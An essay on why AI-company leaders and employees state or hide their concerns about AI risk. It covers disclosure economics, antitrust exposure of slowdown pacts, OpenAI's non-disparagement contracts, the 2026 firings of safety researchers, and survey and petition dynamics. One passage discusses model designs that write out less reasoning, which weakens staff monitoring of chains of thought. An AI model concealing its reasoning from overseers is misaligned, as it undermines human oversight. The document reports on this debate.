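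Legal liability gives companies a reason to publish general warnings but avoid putting specific ones in writing. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, told the Hindustan Times article's reporters that a company limits its liability for securities fraud once the regulator has signed off on its risk disclosures. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to society". Coffee noted that product liability is separate. In a product-liability case, a detailed internal warning, such as an email, may help a plaintiff show that the company knew about a danger and sold the product anyway.

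### Rivals and antitrust law

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity in September 2026 that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Earlier that year, Amodei and Hassabis had said that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone (Semafor, *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*). In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to always hold back a model if its safeguards were not ready, and HK01 reports that the company's executives gave the same reason.

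Competition discourages leaders from admitting that the current pace is dangerous, because listeners will ask why their company does not slow down. But leaders can also cite competition in reply, saying that other companies would carry on, and so voice a great deal of concern without changing anything.

Leaders find it easier to voice concern when their rivals do too. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The endorsements were less spontaneous than their speed suggests. Altman had already told OpenAI staff that week that he was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, The Irish Times reported. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google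 DeepMind for several weeks.

Those talks are legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that courts judge most collaborations by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal whatever their benefits, including price fixing and agreements that only restrict output. A joint promise to slow down AI could fall into this group, and then a good safety reason probably would not make it legal. Companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable.

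In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), alleging that they had agreed to slow down. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's mention of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

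The case was still going in mid-November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the others (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Whatever the outcome, executives have seen their own words used in a complaint within a week. Antitrust law makes it risky for them to say "we will slow down if you do", which is the only offer most of them seem willing to make. It does not stop them from saying that AI is dangerous or from slowing down their own companies.

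### When silence is bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the basic result of an economic model of when firms reveal what they know in 1981. Suppose each firm knows how safe its product is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. It can prove this to buyers at no cost, and buyers know it can. If every firm kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 0.5, so any firm above 0.5 would gain by proving its product's safety. The remaining silent firms would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would disclose too, and so on. In the end, nearly every firm discloses, and buyers take silence as a sign of low safety.

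Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. Call it c, measured in the same units as v. A firm now discloses only if v − c is greater than the average v of the silent firms. If every firm below a cut-off t is silent, that average is t/2. A firm exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

At c = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.2, so the worst fifth of firms stay silent. A firm with v = 0.15 would have 0.05 left after paying to disclose, whereas buyers value a silent firm at 0.1. At c = 0.5 the cut-off is 1 and no firm discloses, because even a perfect firm would have 0.5 left, the same value buyers give a silent firm.

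In this model, buyers' estimate of a silent firm's quality equals the cost of disclosure, so they think better of silent firms when disclosure costs more. Disclosure has real drawbacks for AI companies, such as helping rivals and attackers, and a company hiding a bad result can use these as an excuse. If companies could show their results to a trusted evaluator with few of these drawbacks, their silence would be more suspicious.

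The model also assumes that every firm has a result to disclose. Suppose that disclosure is free again, but half of all firms, good and bad alike, have never run the test, and buyers cannot tell which ones. The silent firms are now a mixture of untested firms, which average 0.5, and tested firms with poor results. The cut-off below which tested firms stay silent, t, satisfies t² + 2t = 1, which makes it about 0.41. Roughly two-fifths of the tested firms can therefore stay silent.

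A firm that would have to publish whatever it found may also choose not to test. It can expect an average result of 0.5, which is what buyers already assume of a firm they know to be untested, so any cost of testing is a reason not to test. A law that required companies to publish test results, but not to run tests, could therefore reduce testing. A company can also limit what it has to report without meaning to. OpenAI's weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack had this effect, though it looks like the result of haste.

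Beliefs are a bigger problem for the model because nobody can verify them. An executive who privately puts the risk of extinction at 20% can just as easily say 1%, and no audit will reveal the lie. Listeners therefore have no reason to assume the worst about an executive who says nothing. They can instead consider what an executive risks by stating a belief. Amodei's refusal of an upbeat publicity campaign is some evidence that he meant his warnings, since it annoyed people whose money he needed, but it is not very strong evidence because shareholders have little power over him.

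### The case that warnings are self-serving

Many critics think AI leaders' warnings are a sales technique. They argue that buyers will assume a product dangerous enough to end the world is also powerful enough to be worth buying. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic's marketing department "is called 'existential risk.'" The timing of some warnings has strengthened the critics' case. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within a fortnight in June 2026, both companies called for a slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public.

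Before Anthropic's IPO, more than 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling the company reckless. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, said Anthropic warned of extinction while presenting the AI behind that risk to investors as a competitive advantage (UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic's IPO*).

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that suit it and hurt its competitors. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with the economist George Stigler's argument, made half a century ago, that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. On this view, the rules would not bankrupt the companies asking for them, because the rules would burden their competitors more.

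The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies this to Anthropic, which it says can afford audits that might put a start-up out of business. The article adds that METR, the evaluator Amodei favours, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

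Several leaders voiced their fears before they had a company to promote. Altman published his blog post about the threat to humanity ten months before OpenAI was founded, and Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. They probably did not invent the fear to sell products that did not yet exist, but they could have exploited it later. A reader of The Obsolete Newsletter, which Lovely writes, objected that Altman's record is consistent with his having played up the risk of extinction to win funding for OpenAI and played it down once that was more profitable. Lovely largely agreed, although he guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015.

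Lovely argues that if fear sold AI, the largest technology companies would be spreading it. The heads of Nvidia, Amazon and Meta have mostly dismissed the risk, and Nvidia's market value still rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out. This is a good answer to claims of an industry-wide conspiracy but a weaker one to the charge against OpenAI and Anthropic, because companies with different products want different rules.

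Microsoft stood to gain from two conflicting positions on open models, according to a comment beneath *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* GitHub, which Microsoft owns, argued against regulating open-source AI, while OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, argued that models above a certain capability should not be open.

The best evidence of sincerity is that leaders and staff express the same fears in private. These fears appear in OpenAI's early emails and Anthropic's staff chats, and Marks wrote that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If executives had made up the danger for outsiders, one would expect the most senior people to be the least worried. Anthropic's prospectus also weakens the theory that the warnings are marketing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentioned existential risk only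 briefly and was written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If such warnings helped sell shares, one would expect the prospectus to emphasize them.

People can honestly fear a technology and still ask for rules that favour them, so a leader's sincerity does not rebut the charge of regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still does not want the AI industry to regulate itself. It is sensible to separate these questions, because a proposal's merits depend on whom it would burden and who would enforce it, not on what its author feels.

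### The Exxon comparison

Exxon, now ExxonMobil, is a well-documented case of an oil company that knew more about global warming than it told the public. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes measured how accurate its private knowledge was in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), published in *Science*. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists for projections of global temperature. They found 16 projections in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections, usually with outside collaborators.

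The researchers compared the temperature trend in each projection with the trend observed from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended if that was earlier. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference between the two trends was statistically consistent with zero. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate by this test. Some documents gave high, low and central versions of the same forecast, and when the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 (83%) were accurate. On average, the projections showed 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent models of the period.

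They also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% means a perfect match and 0% means no better than assuming no warming. The company's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

Exxon's scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

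Supran and colleagues are not neutral. Two of them gave expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the work, according to the university record for Supran and colleagues. They also chose the executives' statements as illustrations instead of sampling them systematically. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so Exxon had not kept all of its science secret. But the gap between Exxon's science and its executives' statements is real, and anyone can compare the written forecasts with measured temperatures.

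Several AI leaders have warned the public about extinction, whereas Exxon's executives spent years casting doubt on warming. AI leaders' private forecasts are also far less certain than those of Exxon's scientists, who were modelling a physical process with decades of measurements behind it. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and a single outcome can't show whether an estimate of 10% was accurate. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

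An AI company's test results and incident logs resemble Exxon's memos much more than its leaders' probability estimates do. The results and logs record things that happened, and outsiders could compare them with what the company was saying at the time.

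## How contracts, equity and dismissal keep employees quiet

Employees who see an AI company's test results and incident logs could tell outsiders about them, but they can lose their job or a lot of money for doing so. Contracts mainly keep former employees quiet, while fear of dismissal silences current ones. Most of the public evidence on both is about OpenAI, whose former staff have leaked documents and talked to reporters. It is unclear whether other companies treat their employees better.

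### OpenAI's exit agreements

Equity, meaning a stake in the company, often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, as Business Insider notes. OpenAI gave its staff share-like units that vested over time, so that employees gradually earned the right to keep them. Until May 2024, however, people could lose even vested units when they left. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the arrangement in two reports for the news site Vox, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes. Her reports, leaked documents and former employees' accounts show how it worked:

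1. The equity papers obliged a departing employee to sign a "general release". Lawyers normally use that term for a waiver of legal claims, so even an employee who read the papers closely would have expected something fairly harmless.
2. When the employee left, OpenAI sent a letter telling them to sign within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days.
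3. The release turned out to be a long contract. It included a non-disparagement agreement, in which the employee promised not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life.
4. An employee who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose every vested unit.
5. Former employees could sell their units only at yearly events run by OpenAI, and the company could shut them out. Even people who kept their units had a reason to stay on good terms.

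Companies often pay severance in return for a promise like this, but OpenAI offered departing employees only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The contract also banned departing employees from acknowledging that it existed. A former employee who turned down an interview could not explain why, so a journalist could not tell whether that person was content, uninterested or bound by a contract. Listeners can infer bad news from silence only if they know the person was free to speak. The secrecy also made it harder for employees to learn the terms from departing friends early enough to hire a lawyer.

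### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign, with nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he wrote that he had quit "due to losing confidence" that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and said he had given up the equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future.

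His statement contains no secrets, so a confidentiality duty, which protects private information such as a model's design or a customer list, would have allowed it. A non-disparagement duty would not, because it covers opinions and public facts. A former employee could have breached OpenAI's contract by reading out a newspaper report about the company and calling it worrying. Companies have obvious reasons to keep trade secrets, but it is much harder to see why the public should accept a lifelong ban on criticism from people who know how a frontier AI company works.

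Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024, and Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

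Vox then published documents that cast doubt on both men's accounts. Kwon had signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day demand, in a passage Hasnain quotes. Altman had signed papers dated 10 April 2023 that set up the company holding the equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* takes the documents as a sign that Altman did know. His signature proves that he approved the papers, but he may not have read them closely, since chief executives sign many documents that way.

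In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for its rival Anthropic, made a stronger accusation in a court declaration. He wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. Nobody has published an email or memo that settles the matter.

OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units, but this is a weaker defence than it sounds, because a threat that makes people sign doesn't have to be carried out. Once the terms were public, OpenAI quickly told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo should therefore have kept his equity despite refusing to sign. OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from existing non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Everyone remained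 bound by the duty of confidentiality.

### The SEC complaint and other companies' contracts

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays rewards for useful tips. They alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any right to a reward. They also objected that the non-disparagement clause made no exception for reports to the SEC, whose rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports.

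OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make these disclosures and that it had already changed its exit paperwork. The SEC rarely comments on complaints, and no penalty against OpenAI over this complaint is publicly known.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong in July 2024. He wrote that Anthropic was removing the terms, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Much less is known about what Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI ask departing employees to sign.

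### Two earlier dismissals

A company can still fire its current employees after it loses the power to punish former ones. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* could not establish what information either man had allegedly leaked.

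Aschenbrenner says he shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He had also sent OpenAI's board a memo criticising the company's security. In a podcast interview that June, he said OpenAI had told him it was firing him rather than warning him because of the memo. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, had led to his departure. Neither side disputes that he shared the document and went to the board, but they disagree about whether the document was confidential and which action led to his firing.

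According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI was unusually explicit about why it fired him. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that this made the company look worse. If so, companies have learned to say less about why they dismiss people.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of erotic content on ChatGPT. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", KFGO reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Neither her opposition nor her dismissal is disputed, but the order of events doesn't show that one caused the other, and even if the accusation was false, it could have had another motive. Only an employment tribunal, a court or someone with the internal file could check whether she discriminated against her colleague.

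### The three researchers fired in October 2026

In the best-documented case, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Wang and 393 of her OpenAI colleagues had signed the July petition for tools to pace AI development.

They were also worried about chains of thought, the reasoning steps that many models write out before they act, which staff read to find out what a model is trying to do. Over the summer, people at several AI companies discussed designs that would let models think for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. According to Balesni's account in *The signal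 chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, he discussed the OpenAI proposal with a board member and a senior executive, removed company secrets, and sent it to Greenblatt, whom OpenAI had authorised him to talk to.

Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was examining the Hugging Face attack and had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

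On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company was looking for the leaker. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the team told them it suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read their Signal messages with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

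By their own accounts, which Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* brings together, OpenAI told each of them something different.

| Researcher | OpenAI's reason, as the researcher reports it | The researcher's response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
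| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. She had asked to have it removed, and reported the mistake within minutes |

Korbak said that he got no details and nothing in writing, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

On 8 October the three published an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source for The Information's article and point out that it had damaged their campaign. They say they stayed within their jobs and the company's norms, when OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation. They also ask that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, keep its models' reasoning readable,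 and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and alleged, without giving details, a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the letter about outside evaluators and readable reasoning.

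An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself. That is hard to reconcile with the only reason Wang says she was given, unless the company objected to what she did with the email. Wang says she did not share its contents with anyone. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI has also mentioned a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

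Both sides accept that there was a leak inquiry, that the researchers used Signal to contact Greenblatt, and that Wang opened a sensitive email. They disagree about whether any confidential information left the company improperly and whether the rules were clear. OpenAI could do a lot to settle the second point by publishing the rules that applied in September.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Altman what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply.

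### Why outsiders can't establish the motive

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Balesni called the firings "pretextual". OpenAI's denial that it retaliated is weak evidence against him, because the company would deny it either way. The researchers' denial that they leaked anything is weak evidence for the same reason. OpenAI's refusal to give details may not show that it retaliated, because even thezvi, who is very critical of the company, accepts that it could have legal, ethical and practical reasons for keeping quiet.

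It is also unclear what to make of OpenAI firing three outspoken safety researchers at once. They were the people whose work involved talking to outsiders, so even a neutral search for a leak would probably have led to them. But a company that wanted to get rid of critics could enforce a rule against them that it ignored when others broke it. Korbak described disappearing messages as a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley, and if he is right, many of his colleagues probably used them too.

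The most useful evidence would be a comparison with the other employees the security team questioned in the same inquiry. If some of them had used Signal in the same way as the three and kept their jobs, retaliation would look much more likely. If the three had done something that nobody else did, OpenAI's account would be much more credible. Only OpenAI has the information needed to make that comparison.

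The managers who ordered the leak inquiry, the investigators who read the chats and the leaders who made the final decision could each have had different motives. Balesni said that part of him hoped the cause was a botched investigation, together with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

### How an unexplained dismissal deters others

Dismissals can make other employees more cautious, whatever the real reason for them. In an invented example, an engineer would lose $2 million in unvested equity if her company fired her. She thinks a frank conversation with an outside evaluator carries a 1 in 200 risk of dismissal, which is an expected loss of $10,000. Then the company fires three colleagues who talked to evaluators, without saying exactly what they did. If she now puts the risk at 1 in 20, her expected loss rises to $100,000, while the benefit of the conversation goes mostly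 to other people.

Her colleagues may really have leaked secrets, in which case her own risk has hardly changed, but she can't know that. If the company had described the offence precisely, she could have avoided it and carried on talking. Without a description, her safest course is to avoid the whole subject, including conversations the company wouldn't have objected to.

Clear rules would help, because employees could follow them without guessing. In October, for example, Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. The drawback is that architectures were exactly what Balesni and Greenblatt thought outsiders needed to discuss.

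### Evidence that people did fall silent

The evidence is strongest for OpenAI's former employees before May 2024. Piper wrote in her first report that "no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking", and Gizmodo reported that most departing employees signed the agreement. After OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms, more of them spoke out. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company, and Markov's declaration described Altman as "a person of low integrity", a remark that a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI would have covered. The timing is consistent with the terms having kept former employees quiet, although other things had changed by then, including the lawsuit itself.

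Ending non-disparagement did not free people to discuss everything. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage was that Microsoft had, some employees believed, released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* offers the signers' agreements as one possible reason the charges were so thin. They may also have had little more to tell.

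Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not respond to it.

It is much less clear whether the dismissals of October 2026 silenced anyone. Before them, some OpenAI staff spoke very openly. Balesni had posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. After the firings, thezvi noticed that current staff did not comment on them publicly. But employees tend to avoid discussing a colleague's dismissal, and OpenAI's lawyers may have told staff not to.

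Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and to raise safety concerns. He may well be right, but he is reporting what others told him, and he has a stake in the dispute. Wang's worry that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on" is a prediction. A count of the concerns OpenAI's employees raised, publicly or internally, before and after 1 October would be better evidence than either statement, but nobody seems to have made one.

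The three researchers have spoken publicly about OpenAI since they were fired. When the company agreed terms with four outside evaluators in November, all three publicly objected that the arrangement made it easy for OpenAI to hide things, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But they know firsthand only what happened before they were fired, and a colleague who told them more would risk the same punishment.

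## How joint letters turn private concern into a public position

An employee who fears for her job can still answer an anonymous survey honestly. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked thousands of AI researchers how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Their answers are the best evidence of how common the worry is among people who have no need to hide it, though they provide little information about the leading companies.

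### What researchers say anonymously

AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and 738 (17%) responded. In autumn 2023, it widened the pool to about 20,000 people from six publication venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

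AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It randomly gave each person one version of the question.

| Cause named in the question | 2022: median, mean (answers) | 2023: median, mean (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5%, 15.7% (149) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) |
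| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | Not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655) |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Respondents disagreed widely, and the middle half of answers to the first version spanned 19 percentage points in both years. A separate question asked about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better than people. In 2022, a quarter of respondents saw no chance of an "extremely bad" result such as extinction, while 48% put the chance at 10% or more. That latter share fell to 38% in 2023.

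The second row of the table is odd because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, which includes it. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that this might be due to chance, or to a known mental shortcut that makes a specific story feel more likely than a general one. The gap reappeared in 2023 with much larger samples, so chance is a poor explanation. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The 5% figure is therefore good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

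Sceptics suspect that worried people were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This mostly answers the objection for the median, but less so for the means, which depend on the most worried respondents.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question and still used the 2023 answers as its human baseline. The most widely used figures are therefore three years old.

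They are also a poor guide to what people at frontier AI companies know, because AI Impacts surveyed published authors, many of them academics, and people who work on unreleased models may not publish at all. Respondents from industry also had a median of at least 5%, but "industry" includes far more than the few frontier companies. Nobody seems to have published an anonymous survey of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. The 2026 interviews about automating AI research are newer, but they included far too few people to represent a workforce.

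### Why worried people can stay quiet together

People sometimes state a view in public that differs from the one they hold in private because of social or material pressure they perceive. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and he used it to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe looked stable until 1989 and then fell within months. Many citizens had opposed them for years but pretended to approve, so each saw others who seemed to support the government. This kind of pretence sustains itself because each person who hides an opinion makes others who share it feel more alone.

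Employees at an AI company may stay silent because they are busy, unconcerned, or bound by a contract that restricts what they can say, so silence is not always preference falsification. At a company where most people talk about extinction, an employee who finds the idea silly may also hide that view and sign a letter to fit in. Surveying employees anonymously before they decide whether to sign would help to separate these cases.

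In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how a group can move suddenly from silence to action. His main example was riots, but the model also applies to letters. Suppose a company has 100 employees who all agree with a letter criticising it. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must sign before she will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one employee at each number.

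The person with threshold 0 signs first. That signature is enough for the person with threshold 1, their two signatures are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed. If the person with threshold 1 instead wanted two colleagues to sign first, the first person would still sign, but nobody else would sign after seeing only one name, so the letter would end with a single signature.

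The two groups are almost identical. The average threshold is 49.5 in the first and 49.51 in the second, and all 100 people in each group agree with the letter. But a journalist who counted signatures would conclude that the letter had wide support at the first company and only one supporter at the second.

Organisers can get round this by promising to keep every name secret unless at least 50 people sign. Anyone who signs then knows that if her name is published, at least 49 others will appear with it, so everyone with a threshold of 49 or less can sign straight away. The second group still has exactly 50 such people, because the cautious second person needs only two colleagues. Once the letter is published with those 50 names, the person who was waiting for 50 signs, followed by the person who was waiting for 51, and so on until all 100 have signed.

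The pledge has exactly as many signers as it needs. If one of those 50 people had wanted 60 colleagues to sign with her, it would have failed with 49 signatures. But the failure would have stayed secret, and the organisers could have tried again with a lower number. The signers have to trust the organisers not to leak a partial list.

Some signatures influence other people more than others do, but the simplest version of Granovetter's threshold model counts them all equally. A chief executive's name on a letter makes it much safer for that company's staff to sign, and may even make some of them uneasy about not signing.

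### What a public list adds

Suppose two researchers at rival companies both think AI development is moving too fast, and each suspects that the other agrees. Neither can count on the other's support, because neither knows whether the other would admit to this view or whether the other expects her to. Once both have signed a public letter, each knows the other's view, knows that the other knows hers, and so on. This is called common knowledge, and people need something close to it before they can safely act together. An anonymous survey can't provide it, because it shows how many people are worried but not who they are.

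John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed a petition in July 2026. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

At least two people whom AI Impacts thanked by name for taking part in its 2022 survey, Julian Schrittwieser and Karan Singhal, also appear to have signed that 2026 petition, as employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers can see the names on the petition but can't look up how either person answered the survey.

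### Two letters from before the AI boom

Leo Szilard, a physicist working on the atomic bomb project in Chicago, wrote the best-known petition by scientists about their own invention. He and 69 colleagues signed the version dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first bomb test. They asked President Truman to consider the moral responsibilities involved and not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had made detailed surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. Szilard had softened an earlier draft to attract more signatures.

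The petition went up through the army, which was slow to deliver it, and Truman probably never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The army kept the petition classified for years, so it remained a private expression of concern. Its 70 signers learned from it who else shared their concern, but it could not put public pressure on anyone.

Google's staff had more success in 2018. The company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees told their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a signed letter that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

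In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. Bad press and the resignations must have contributed, but the head of Google's cloud business reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. This is the strongest case of the six for a letter changing company policy. The employees had asked for something Google could do alone, and the contract was small compared with the trouble it was causing.

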